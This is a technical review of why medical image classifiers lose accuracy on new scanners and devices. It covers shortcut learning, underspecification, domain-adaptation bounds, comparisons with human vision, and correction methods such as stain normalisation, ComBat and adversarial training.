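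| What the classifier uses | Training hospital | Machine unrelated to disease | Allocation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Real sign only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Both | 93% | 72% | 51% |

The classifier that uses both is the most accurate at the training hospital, so training favours it and an ordinary test there would select it. At a hospital with the reverse allocation, its accuracy is little better than chance. A clearer sign of disease reduces the harm, as the hip-fracture results from Adelaide suggested. If the sign followed N(4,1) in sick patients, the combined classifier's accuracy would fall from 99% at the training hospital to 93% at the other, while a classifier using the sign alone would stay at 98%.

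### Equally good networks that differ on a new camera

In the shortcut example, using the machine as a cue improves accuracy at the training hospital, so different networks trained there would tend to share the same fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that perform equally well on new data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. One of them may handle a new device well, but the developer can't identify it with the usual test.

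They tested this with a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. The network learned first from everyday photographs, then from eye images taken in the United States and India. They repeated the second stage ten times with the same data and code, changing only the random starting values. They then tested all ten networks on 3,712 images from the usual sources and 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data.

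The networks' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Smaller image sets produce more variation by chance, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks also had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different curves on the new one. A threshold chosen on the familiar cameras could therefore produce different error rates on the new camera, depending on which network the developer kept.

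The experiment included only one new camera type, and the team plotted each AUC relative to the average of the ten networks and the spread on the standard test. The results therefore show that the networks differed, but not how many patients would have received a different diagnosis. The five copies of the Moorfields segmentation network also disagreed with one another on Spectralis scans.

Even a small change in an image can have a large effect on a good network, so the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect. D'Amour and colleagues showed this for a simplified network with random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights. For any one such network, they could find a small fixed change to the inputs that roughly tripled its error but hardly affected a second network with the same error on ordinary data. They chose the change to harm the first network, and a real scanner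 is unlikely to match that worst case so exactly.

Random starting values also make it harder to choose between products. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that 86% of medical image classification papers had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming to beat a rival method. That estimate did not include differences between training runs, and a claim of superiority needs more evidence when they are included.

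### A limit on the error, and why it is too loose

Theorists have tried to calculate how bad performance on a new device could be. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a source, here the old device, and a target, here the new one. For a class H of possible classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in the class satisfies

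ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

The terms are as follows:

- ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate on the new device, and ε_S(h) its error rate on the old one.
- d̂ measures how different the two devices' images are. For any two classifiers in H, take the share of images on which they disagree, and find how much that share changes between devices. The largest change for any pair, estimated from unlabelled images, is ½ d̂. It lies between 0 and 1.
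- The square-root term allows for chance in that estimate. It depends on m′, the number of unlabelled images from each device, and on d, the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension is the largest number of images that classifiers in H can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible they are.
- λ is the lowest total error, on both devices added together, that any single classifier in H can achieve.

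The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. On the old device, the two can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong. Moving to the new device can raise their rate of disagreement by at most half the distance between the devices. Adding the error of h* on the new device to their rate of disagreement there gives an upper limit on the error of h.

The limit rarely gives a useful number. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each source and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone would be about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews. Neural networks are far more flexible than these classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues state that the limits they plot are not numerical estimates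 of the error.

The distance term can stay large even with unlimited images. Suppose one classifier in H labels every image from the new device positive and every image from the old one negative, and another labels everything negative. They disagree on all the new images and none of the old ones, so ½ d̂ is 1. The limit on error is then at least 1, which is useless to the clinic because no error rate can exceed 1. Real cases are usually close to this, since networks can often recognise the hospital or scanner almost perfectly. Yet a classifier that detects disease may not use those differences at all. The limit depends on whichever pair of classifiers in H has the largest gap in disagreement between the two devices. It is therefore the same for all classifiers with equal error on the old device, and couldn't have separated the ten retinal networks.

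λ causes a different difficulty, because estimating it requires diagnoses for images from the new device. A clinic that had enough of these could measure the classifier's error directly. When Ben-David and colleagues applied the theory to reviews, they assumed that λ was small enough to ignore. That is reasonable if one classifier could read both devices well, but not if the new device hides the disease.

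Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, looked for better limits. They listed 25, none of which had been fully calculated in its original paper. They then tested four on handwritten digits and X-rays, under conditions that favoured the theory. All four came out above 1, the highest possible error rate, on both tasks. The limits rise as a network's weights move further from a starting guess, and some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to improve that guess.

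One of the favourable conditions was overlap, which means that any image that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. A scanner with visibly different noise or sharpness breaks this condition, so the improved limits don't apply to it.

The theory is still useful for deciding what to look for. In the product-review experiments, a rough estimate of the distance between product types tracked the drop in performance between them. But the estimate is no longer informative when a classifier can tell all the sources apart almost perfectly, as with the blood-cell collections.

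### Whether more data and larger models solve the problem

Variety in the training data directly addresses the cause of these failures. In the graininess example, adding images from device B, with sick and healthy patients in equal proportions, would make the loss depend on w₂. Training would then push w₂ towards zero, because graininess is unrelated to the diagnosis. A third device could still cause the same problem if it changed a property that was constant on both A and B.

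Ben-David and colleagues extend their limit to several sources. The distance term compares the new device with a weighted mixture of the old ones, so extra devices help if some mixture of them resembles the new one. More data from a very different device can even hurt. With values typical of their review data, once a developer has about 3,130 labelled examples from the target, in theory it is better to ignore all other sources, however large. This result concerns the mathematical limit, and real networks may still benefit from the other data.

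In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how adding a second source of training images affects chest X-ray classifiers. They trained networks to detect nine findings on images from one of four public collections, then retrained them with a second collection added. They divided the test patients into four groups, sick and healthy at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. That accuracy fell in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%) after the second collection was added, even though the added images came from the same hospital as half of the test groups and so should have been especially helpful. When the team kept the total number of training images constant, accuracy in the worst group fell in 51% of comparisons.

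This probably happened because each finding was more common at some hospitals than at others, so a model trained on two combined collections could use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. If disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a model that favours a diagnosis of disease at A and of health at B will do better on sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and worse on healthy patients at A and sick patients at B. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the first two groups and fell for the other two. Adding data nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often harmed detection of pneumonia, which was harder to recognise. This fits the calculation above, in which the shortcut did less harm when the sign of disease was clearer.

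Some of this harm may arise because a network trained on fewer sick patients tends to give lower probabilities, so it misses more disease at a fixed threshold. Compton and colleagues found harm more often when the added hospital had less disease. The collections also differed in more than their machines. Discarding images until both hospitals had the same share of disease often helped, but sometimes the result was worse than training on one hospital alone.

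Carloni and colleagues tested device variety more directly in pathology. They trained classifiers on images from two to six scanner types, using a method that rewards similar results across scanners. On a test set from six types, agreement between scanners improved with each added type up to five, then levelled off. Training on only three types improved agreement by 27%, which suggests some benefit for scanners not used in training. But with five types, nearly every scanner type in the test set was also in the training set, so the plateau doesn't show that five are enough to prepare a classifier for an unfamiliar scanner.

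Larger models perform better on average, but training can still produce networks that behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 copies of a standard network with 30 copies of a much larger one that was first trained on a very large image collection. The table shows average accuracy on everyday photographs, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | Standard network | Larger network |
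|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger network was far more accurate on every altered set. Its copies differed less from one another on pixelated images but more on the other two sets, and accuracy on ordinary images only weakly predicted which copy would do best. These models date from 2020 and the photographs aren't medical, but among the pathology foundation models compared earlier, the larger ones weren't reliably more stable either.

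A developer with images of enough sick and healthy patients from each device can measure performance on each one separately and ensure that the device used does not predict the diagnosis. Separate measurements are needed because a good overall average can hide poor performance on one device. If a device supplies 2% of the test images, an error rate 30 percentage points higher than on the rest would raise the overall error rate by only 0.6 points. Success on ten devices also does not guarantee success on an eleventh, or on one of the ten after a software update.

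## What laboratory studies of vision say about human robustness

If clinicians cope better than networks with a new scanner, the reason must be how people see or what clinicians have learned. Vision researchers have tested several explanations by comparing people's and networks' answers on altered images, or by measuring how people's perception changes. Only one of these experiments involved radiologists, and none used images of the same patients from two scanners.

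| Possible explanation | Who took part | What they looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Readers use cues that a new device leaves intact | Radiologists | Blurred mammograms |
| Human vision uses a narrower range of detail | Lay people | Everyday photographs with added noise |
| Human vision copes with distortions it has never met | Lay people | Photographs with noise, blur and other distortions |
| Human vision adjusts to the images in view | Lay people | Patches of mammograms |
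| Clinicians draw on experience, anatomy and other information | Clinicians | Ordinary clinical images, in comparisons not designed to test this |

### Different cues

Every image is a sum of light and dark waves of different lengths, and spatial frequency is the number of waves per millimetre. Broad shading consists of low frequencies, while sharp edges and tiny specks need high ones. Blurring an image weakens the high frequencies most. Devices differ in the highest frequency they can record. Recording a wave takes at least two pixels per wavelength, so the GE mammography machine described near the start, with 100-micrometre pixels, cannot record waves shorter than 0.2 mm. The Hologic machines, with 70-micrometre pixels, can record them down to 0.14 mm.

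In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues blurred mammograms to find out which frequencies radiologists and networks depend on. Their filter multiplied the strength of each frequency f by exp(−f²/2f₀²), where f₀ sets the amount of blur. If f₀ is one wave per millimetre, a 2 mm wave keeps 88% of its contrast, a 1 mm wave keeps 61% and a 0.5 mm wave keeps 14%. The team used the original images and eight levels of blur, with f₀ corresponding to wavelengths from 0.17 to 4 mm.

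Ten radiologists read the same 720 screening examinations from New York University (NYU) and judged whether each breast contained cancer. Each radiologist saw each examination once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, because a second look at the same case would not have been independent of the first. The networks, five copies of each of two designs, read every examination at every level. To fill the gaps in the radiologists' results, the team fitted a statistical model in which

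log-odds of answering "cancer" = b + μ + γ + ν

Here b depends on the type of lesion, μ on the examination, γ on the amount of blur for that type of lesion, and ν on the reader. These terms separate the effect of blur from the difficulty of the case and the habits of the reader. The team then used the model to estimate how well the answers distinguished cancers from other cases.

| Type of lesion | Radiologists | Networks trained on sharp images | Networks trained on equally blurred images |
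|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium specks | Worse with blur | Worse with blur | Still worse with blur, but slightly less so |
| Soft tissue lesions | Almost unchanged | Worse with blur | Almost unchanged |

Blur removes calcium specks, so both the radiologists and the networks did worse on them. The radiologists' performance began to fall with mild blur, and the networks' only with stronger blur. A scanner that produced slightly blurrier images could therefore affect the radiologists' performance first. Makino and colleagues consider it inconclusive whether radiologists and networks rely on different cues for the specks.

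For soft tissue lesions (masses and areas where the tissue looks distorted or differs from the other breast), blur hardly affected the radiologists but made the networks worse at separating cancers from other cases. Networks trained on equally blurred images did about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp ones, so the blurred images still contained enough information for the diagnosis. The original networks had come to depend on fine detail that they didn't need. A new scanner could cause the same kind of failure by changing that detail.

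To find where this detail lay, the team had seven radiologists mark up to three suspicious areas per image in a subset of 120 examinations. Blurring everything outside those areas harmed the networks' performance on soft tissue lesions about as much as blurring the whole image, which suggests that the networks used fine detail scattered across the breast. But the marked areas were boxes only about 250 pixels wide, so blurring the outside altered far more of the image than blurring the inside.

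In a preprint with the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks rely on the borders of soft tissue lesions and radiologists on their bright interiors. Blur softens a border but leaves the interior bright, so their proposal would explain the main result. They did not test it, and it fits poorly with their finding that much of the detail lay outside the suspicious areas. The published paper instead mentions that networks tend to rely more on texture than on shape.

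The evidence that the radiologists' performance held steady also comes from few cancers. The examinations included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so the ten radiologists together made about 33 readings of these lesions at each of the nine levels of blur. If they caught 70% of them, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 16 percentage points either way, so a moderate loss could go unnoticed. Makino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which simulated motion blur did make radiologists worse at finding malignant lesions. Radiologists also see blurred mammograms at work, because patients move, so practice may explain part of their steadiness.

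The experiment shows that a change in sharpness can cause a network to make errors while barely affecting a radiologist, at least for some lesions. However, most of the blur was much stronger than the difference in sharpness between the GE and Hologic detectors, and switching machines also changes noise and contrast.

### A narrower range of detail

Some noise may not affect people because it falls outside the range of frequencies they use. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured this range for everyday objects. Fourteen people, recruited online, viewed grey low-contrast photographs and chose among 16 categories such as dog, chair and truck. Most of the photographs carried noise confined to one of seven frequency bands, at one of four strengths. If noise in a band makes recognition fail, the viewer must depend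 on that band. For each band, the team found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the seven results. The width of the curve gives the range of frequencies in use. The team gave the same test to 76 neural networks.

The range of noise frequencies that disturbed people was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' ranges were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, with the highest frequency about 5 to 63 times the lowest. Noise that is too fine or too coarse to disturb a person can therefore disrupt a network. If a new detector added graininess at frequencies that disrupt only the network, an AI's scores might change while radiologists noticed no difficulty.

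The human range may differ for medical images. Finding calcium specks requires finer detail than recognising a dog, and radiologists can zoom in, which turns fine detail into broader waves on the screen. The measurement was also coarse, since each band of noise was an octave wide.

A narrow range may not be what makes people robust, either. Some of the networks were trained adversarially, which teaches a network to withstand tiny changes designed to cause an error. The better these networks withstood such changes, the wider their range was. When shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, people go by the shape about 99% of the time, while most of the networks did so only 10% to 20%. Across all the networks, those with narrower ranges relied more on shape, and the width of the range accounted for 29% of the variation in this reliance. This is a correlation,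 and Subramanian and colleagues did not narrow a network's range to see whether it became more robust.

### Distortions that are new to the viewer

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known networks on photographs with 12 kinds of distortion. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments. The networks process an image in a single pass, so people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise meant to limit further processing in the brain.

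People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better with low contrast and two other distortions, and much better with noise, blur and rotation. With strong noise, one network answered "bottle" for almost every picture. In a medical classifier with only two answers, such a bias would either cause many false alarms or miss most of the disease.

The team then trained new networks on distorted photographs. Each network did better than people on the distortion it had been trained on, but this rarely helped with other distortions. For example, a network trained on uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and vice versa. Even networks trained on eight kinds of distortion correctly classified only 11% to 14% of images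 with a kind of noise left out of their training, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Differences between real scanners are usually smaller than these distortions. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the team never tested people on salt-and-pepper noise and relied on an informal impression that it is about as hard for them as uniform noise.

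Later networks have closed much of the gap. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), 90 people and 52 networks classified 17 sets of altered photographs. The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets. People remained more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and blurred images. Their advantage with blur agrees with the results for soft tissue lesions in mammograms.

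The amount of training data made the largest difference. Standard networks were trained on about 1 million photographs, and the most robust on between 14 million and 940 million. The NYU mammography collection contains 229,426 examinations with at least four images each, or roughly a million images, so networks trained on it have about as much data as the standard ones. These results make it less likely that human vision has a robustness that networks can't acquire. However, the very large collections may have included pictures resembling the test images, and people might have done better with more time, which radiologists have.

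Networks that matched people's accuracy still made different mistakes. Two viewers who are each right on 95% of images will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of them even if their errors are unrelated, so the team measured agreement beyond chance. On the 12 sets where the best networks led, more accurate networks were no more likely to fail on the same images as people. An AI could match radiologists' accuracy on a new device and still miss cancers that they find easy. Researchers are still studying this mismatch, for example in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026).

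A network may also become robust without seeing as people do. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) stress that a mechanism can be sufficient for a visual task without being necessary. For example, the mammography networks trained on blurred images coped with blur on soft tissue lesions without being redesigned to resemble human vision.

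### Adjusting to the images in view

Human vision constantly adapts to what a person is looking at. After someone stares at a red surface, a grey one looks greenish. A classifier with fixed settings gives an image the same score regardless of which images it processed before. If a new scanner gave every image slightly more contrast, a reader's vision might cancel out part of the change, while the classifier's scores would stay shifted.

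Kompaniez, Abbey and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptation Aftereffects in the Perception of Radiological Images*, found that looking at mammograms can cause visual adaptation. Their six observers were not radiologists, and two were members of the research team. They looked at patches of dense or fatty breast tissue for a minute, then judged blends of the two. A blend looked fattier after dense patches and denser after fatty ones. The effect carried over to patches from other mammograms, so the observers had adapted to the type of texture and not just to one image. The patches they stared at also came to look less distinctly dense or fatty.

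Blur is closer to the kind of difference found between devices. In everyday scenes, contrast falls to about half each time the spatial frequency doubles. In the mammograms used in *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* (Kompaniez-Dunigan, Abbey and colleagues, 2018), it fell to about 38%, which makes them look blurrier than most scenes. After five lay observers viewed original mammograms on one side of a screen and sharpened versions on the other, test images looked too sharp where the originals had been and too blurred where the sharpened versions had been. Such adaptation would tend to make images from a softer or sharper machine look normal after a while.

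Adaptation may also help people find abnormalities. Kompaniez-Dunigan and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, observers found simulated lesions faster after viewing mammograms of the same density type. The lesions were simple bright spots, which are easier to define than real tumours.

But adaptation responds to the patients as well as the machine. After a radiologist views a series of dense breasts, the next woman's breasts might look fattier than they are. Sharma and Tapadiva had a similar difficulty when they re-standardised blood-cell features using batches of mostly neutrophils. Misjudging density could matter, because dense tissue can hide tumours and radiologists judge density by eye. It isn't known whether the effect is large enough to change a radiologist's rating. Kompaniez and colleagues designed their procedure to produce strong adaptation, and it was very different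 from reading a series of complete mammograms.

Neither study tested radiologists or changed the machine. Kompaniez and colleagues suggest that radiologists may adapt faster to types of image they already know, which would help those who alternate between machines. If adaptation matters in practice, readers should do worst on their first cases from a new machine and improve during the session. Researchers could test this by recording the order in which readers see the cases.

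### Experience, anatomy and other information

Experience with several devices could explain much of the difference without any special property of human vision. It is unfair to compare a radiologist who has read images from five machines with a network trained on images from only one. The Moorfields specialists, for example, already knew the scanner that was missing from the network's training data. If experience is the main reason, a reader trained on a single device should also struggle with a second one, but the studies described earlier did not test such readers.

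Clinicians also know what an image can and cannot show. An eye specialist is unlikely to mistake a clearer view of the choroid for extra layers of retina, as the Moorfields network did. Clinicians are also unlikely to be misled by artefacts, which are marks that don't come from the patient's anatomy or disease. Dermatologists know that ink is not a sign of cancer, but Makino and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that had learned to associate surgeons' pen marks with melanoma, which raised its false positive rate by 40% in an external validation. Such knowledge probably helps more when a device adds something recognisable than when it slightly changes the texture of the whole image.

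Comparing one side of the body with the other can cancel out a device's effect. If matching areas in the left and right breasts have brightness L and R, and a new machine adds d to both, the difference is (L + d) − (R + d), which is still L − R. This works only if the machine changes both sides equally, and it does not bring back calcium specks hidden by noise. Having images of both breasts also isn't enough to protect a network from image changes. One of the two designs in the blur experiment processed several images from an examination together, and blur still worsened its performance.

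Earlier images are less reliable for this purpose. If a woman's last mammogram came from the old machine, comparing it with a new one gives the true change plus d, so healthy tissue may appear to have changed. But an earlier image can show that a suspicious spot has been there for years, whichever machine took it. On balance, earlier images could help or hinder the reader after a change of machine.

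Clinical notes do not depend on the scanner. The Moorfields specialists always had notes when they read the Spectralis scans, so that study does not show how much the notes helped them on the second device. In the blur experiment, the radiologists judged a single composite of images from the current examination, so earlier mammograms and notes probably don't explain why blur affected them so little.

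No experiment that changed only the scanner directly supports any of these explanations. Experience seems the most likely main reason, because it accounts for the clinical results without assuming anything unusual about human vision, and because networks also improve when they learn from more varied images. Researchers could test the role of other information by having clinicians read scans from a familiar and an unfamiliar device, first with all the usual information and then without the notes, the earlier images or the images of the other side of the body. If one of these makes readers robust, removing it should worsen their readings more on the unfamiliar device.

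## Attempts to make classifiers hold across devices

If experience with varied images protects human readers, varied training images should help a network too. Developers have tried this, and they have also tried altering the image before the network receives it or the score afterwards. Whether each method works also helps to show what went wrong. A clinic can correct a constant change in the scores with simple arithmetic, but a sign of disease that looks different on the new device usually calls for retraining, as at Moorfields. No method can recover a sign that the device has removed.

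Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, measured how much of a scanner's effect on a foundation model's features is a constant offset. In the SCORPION collection of rescanned tissue, they calculated the distance between each region's features on a Leica scanner and on another scanner. They then subtracted the second scanner's average shift, estimated from other slides. For a scanner they treated as new, they could subtract only the average shift of the remaining scanners.

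| Foundation model | Distance, no correction | Known scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prost40M | 18.7 | 11.3 | 15.9 |
| DistillPath | 17.6 | 13.8 | 15.8 |

Subtracting a known scanner's own offset removed 39% of the distance for one model and 21% for the other. Most of the distance therefore varied from one piece of tissue to the next. Subtracting an offset learned from other scanners helped little. The study, a preprint, did not test diagnoses, so it is unclear how much the remaining distance matters to a patient.

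### Standardising the image

The simplest remedy gives every image the same average colour and contrast. Reinhard normalisation, a common method in pathology, replaces each value x in a colour channel with

x* = m_ref + s_ref (x − m)/s

where m and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the image, and m_ref and s_ref are those of a reference image. Macenko normalisation first estimates the colours of the stains and then replaces them with the reference's. Both methods need only one reference image and no diagnoses.

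A similar adjustment recovered about a quarter of the loss in the glaucoma study, but in pathology it can leave a shortcut intact. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) describes tests in which the link between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger during training. At the strongest link, several foundation models had an AUC near 0 even after Reinhard normalisation. An AUC that low means the classifier ranked almost every pair of slides the wrong way round, probably because it had learned to recognise the hospital and the test reversed the link. Macenko normalisation worked better, but according to *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025), features often still identify the hospital after normalisation.

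Colour normalisation adjusts only colour, so images still differ in sharpness, noise and compression. It can also remove medical information. Tumour tissue packed with cell nuclei is naturally darker and bluer than healthy tissue, and matching every image to one reference makes the two look more alike.

Standardisation can also determine which parts of a scan the network receives. Lee, Qiu and colleagues tested this on chest CT scans from four hospitals in *Taming Domain Shift in Multi-source CT-Scan Classification via Input-Space Standardization* (2025). Scans of COVID-19 patients averaged about 274 slices at one hospital and 47 at another. The team cropped each scan to the lungs and then chose eight slices at fixed points in the distribution of lung tissue. For COVID-19 scans, the distance between the hospitals' average features was 1.06 without standardisation, 3.49 with cropping alone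 and 0.87 with both steps.

Lee and colleagues report a 75% reduction in feature distances, but this figure compares the full method with cropping alone. Compared with no standardisation, the reduction was 18% for COVID-19 scans and 62% for other scans. The distances also come from separately trained networks, whose features may differ in scale.

### Redrawing images in another device's style

Image translation uses a generator to make a picture from one device look as if another device had taken it. UW Ophthalmology's *Training Deep Learning Models to Work on Multiple Devices by Cross-Domain Learning* describes GANSeg, a program that outlines the layers of the retina. Its developers had labels for scans from a Heidelberg Spectralis but not for scans from a Topcon machine. They used a generator to redraw the Heidelberg scans in the Topcon style, and trained the outlining network on both versions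 with the same labels. It outlined Topcon scans better than a network trained only on Heidelberg scans. On new Heidelberg scans, its overlap with human outlines ranged from 70% to 100%, depending on the layer, which was as good as the agreement between human graders.

This avoids the hand labelling that the Moorfields team needed for its second scanner. As with the simulated scanners described earlier, however, the generator may also copy differences between the patients, for example by adding fluid if more of the Topcon patients had it. During training, added fluid would make the image's label wrong. Translating the training images is still safer than translating each patient's scan before the classifier receives it, because in the clinic added fluid could cause a false alarm and an erased lesion could hide disease.

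### ComBat harmonisation

ComBat corrects many measurements at once, such as a network's features or the brightness at each point of a brain scan. Statisticians developed it for genetic data from different laboratories. For patient j on device i, it assumes that each measurement follows

y_ij = α + βx_j + γ_i + δ_i ε_ij

Here α is the overall average, x_j is a known characteristic such as age, β is its effect, γ_i is the amount that the device adds, δ_i is the factor by which it stretches the spread, and ε_ij is the remaining variation. ComBat estimates these values from a group of patients on each device. It makes the estimates of γ and δ steadier by pulling them towards their average across all the measurements. The corrected value is

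y*_ij = (y_ij − α − βx_j − γ_i)/δ_i + α + βx_j

ComBat can remove differences caused by disease along with those caused by the device. Suppose a feature averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones on every device. It then averages 0.2 at a clinic where 10% of patients are sick and 1.0 at a clinic where half are. Without the diagnoses, ComBat treats the 0.8 difference as a device effect and removes it. Ignoring the change in spread, a healthy patient at the second clinic then scores 0.8 lower than a healthy patient at the first. Re-standardising blood-cell features failed for the same reason when neutrophils dominated the batch. Researchers can include the diagnosis as x_j, but a clinic doesn't yet know a new patient's diagnosis when it uses the classifier.

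Sharifian, Azimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating MRI Domain Shift in Sex Classification*, applied ComBat to brain scans from two public collections, IXI and OASIS3. They trained a network on one collection to tell men from women and tested it on the other.

| Training scans | Test scans | Balanced accuracy, before and after ComBat | AUC, before and after ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXI | OASIS3 | 0.50, 0.61 | 0.61, 0.68 |
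| OASIS3 | IXI | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.86 |

In the second row, ComBat greatly improved the ranking but hardly improved the decisions. If the scores of men and women followed normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.86 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.77. The threshold was probably still in the wrong place, so a clinic would have had to reset it as well as apply ComBat.

The experiment probably overstates how well ComBat works. The team harmonised the training and test scans and set ComBat to preserve differences between the sexes, so the correction seems to have used the sex labels that the network had to predict. The collections also differ in their participants as well as their scanners, since IXI contains healthy volunteers and OASIS3 contains older adults, some with Alzheimer's disease.

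A larger test of ComBat found little benefit. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) used slides from two hospitals for each of four cancer tasks. They trained classifiers on six foundation models, varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides over five levels from none to complete, and tested all the classifiers on slides without the link. They then combined the balanced accuracy at all five levels into one score. ComBat lowered this score in 34 of 48 set-ups, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 percentage points. It raised the score in 9 of 12 set-ups for cancer in lymph nodes but lowered it in 11 of 12 for one of the breast cancer tasks, by as much as 8.5 points.

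This kind of correction would fail if one hospital supplied all the sick patients and another all the healthy ones, because no calculation could then separate the effect of the hospital from that of the disease.

### Training on more varied images

Adding images from real devices to the training set can make a classifier worse if the device predicts the disease, as the chest X-ray experiments of Compton and colleagues suggested. But *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that the foundation models it tested performed better on new stains and scanners when training included a few slides with varied staining.

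Augmentation imitates such variety by altering existing images. In stain augmentation, software separates a tissue image into its stains, changes the strength of each at random and recombines them. The network is trained on the same tissue in many colours, so it learns to rely less on exact shades. The method needs no images from the new device, but it prepares the network only for the kinds of change its developers thought of. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, used strong augmentation to train a small add-on for foundation models. The models' features then carried fewer traces of the collection the images came from, though the team claims only that the features "may" be more robust.

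A generator can provide more realistic variation. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) describes training a network to give similar features to a real mammogram and a generated version showing how another scanner might have recorded the same breast. This worked better than standard contrastive training, even when the standard training also included the generated images. The pairing itself therefore helped, perhaps because it shows the network exactly which differences to ignore. The generator still has to learn each scanner's style from real images.

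Real rescans provide such pairs without a generator. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduces SPECTRA, which adjusts an existing foundation model with images of the same tissue under 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks two combinations of scanner and stain, and 900 places in the tissue.
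2. For each place in the first set of images, the network has to identify the matching place among all 900 in the second.
3. All 900 candidates share a scanner and a stain, so recognising the equipment doesn't help. The network can find the match only from the tissue.

The team kept two scanners and three stains out of training and tested whether the features could find the matching place among 256 candidates. Across scanners, the success rate was 75% to 98% before training, depending on the foundation model, and above 99% for all seven models afterward. Matching across stains was harder, with success rates of 88% to 93% after training. The test used the same tissue as the training, so it does not show how well the method handles new tissue on a new scanner.

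The average AUC over 38 classification tasks also rose for all seven models, which suggests that the training removed little medical information. But calibration got worse for several models. Features that match better across scanners can still lead to misleading probabilities, so a clinic would have to check its thresholds even after this kind of training.

A developer without rescans can use unlabelled images from the new device. In *Robust Cross-Domain Generalization Using Unlabeled Target Data with Source-Domain Supervision*, Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline bones in ultrasound images of children's wrists. For training, they had labels for images from a Philips probe but not for images from a TeleMED probe. The networks first learned to fill in hidden parts of the TeleMED images and to recognise related images, then learned the outlines from the Philips labels.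 Overlap with the reference outlines on TeleMED images improved by more than 6%. The method also combined two networks, which may account for some of the gain.

### Training a network to hide the device

Adversarial training penalises features that reveal the device. One part of the network turns the image into features, a second predicts the disease from them, and a third tries to predict the device. The third part learns to reduce its own loss, L_device, while the first part learns to reduce

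L_disease − λ L_device

so it benefits when the device becomes harder to recognise. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, a gradient reversal layer changes the sign of the device predictor's training signal before it reaches the first part. The developer needs images from at least two devices and the name of the device for each image.

Several teams report success. *H&E Adversarial Network* (2021) trained networks to ignore stain colour in colon and prostate slides, and reported better results than five other techniques across eleven datasets. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) added an adversarial component to existing foundation models. This made the hospital much harder to predict from the models' features, while disease classification performance stayed the same or improved.

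Adversarial training conflicts with diagnosis when disease and device are linked. In the chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Given equal numbers of images from each hospital, 97% of the pneumonia images would come from Mount Sinai. Features that detected pneumonia perfectly would therefore also help identify the hospital, so adversarial training would penalise them.

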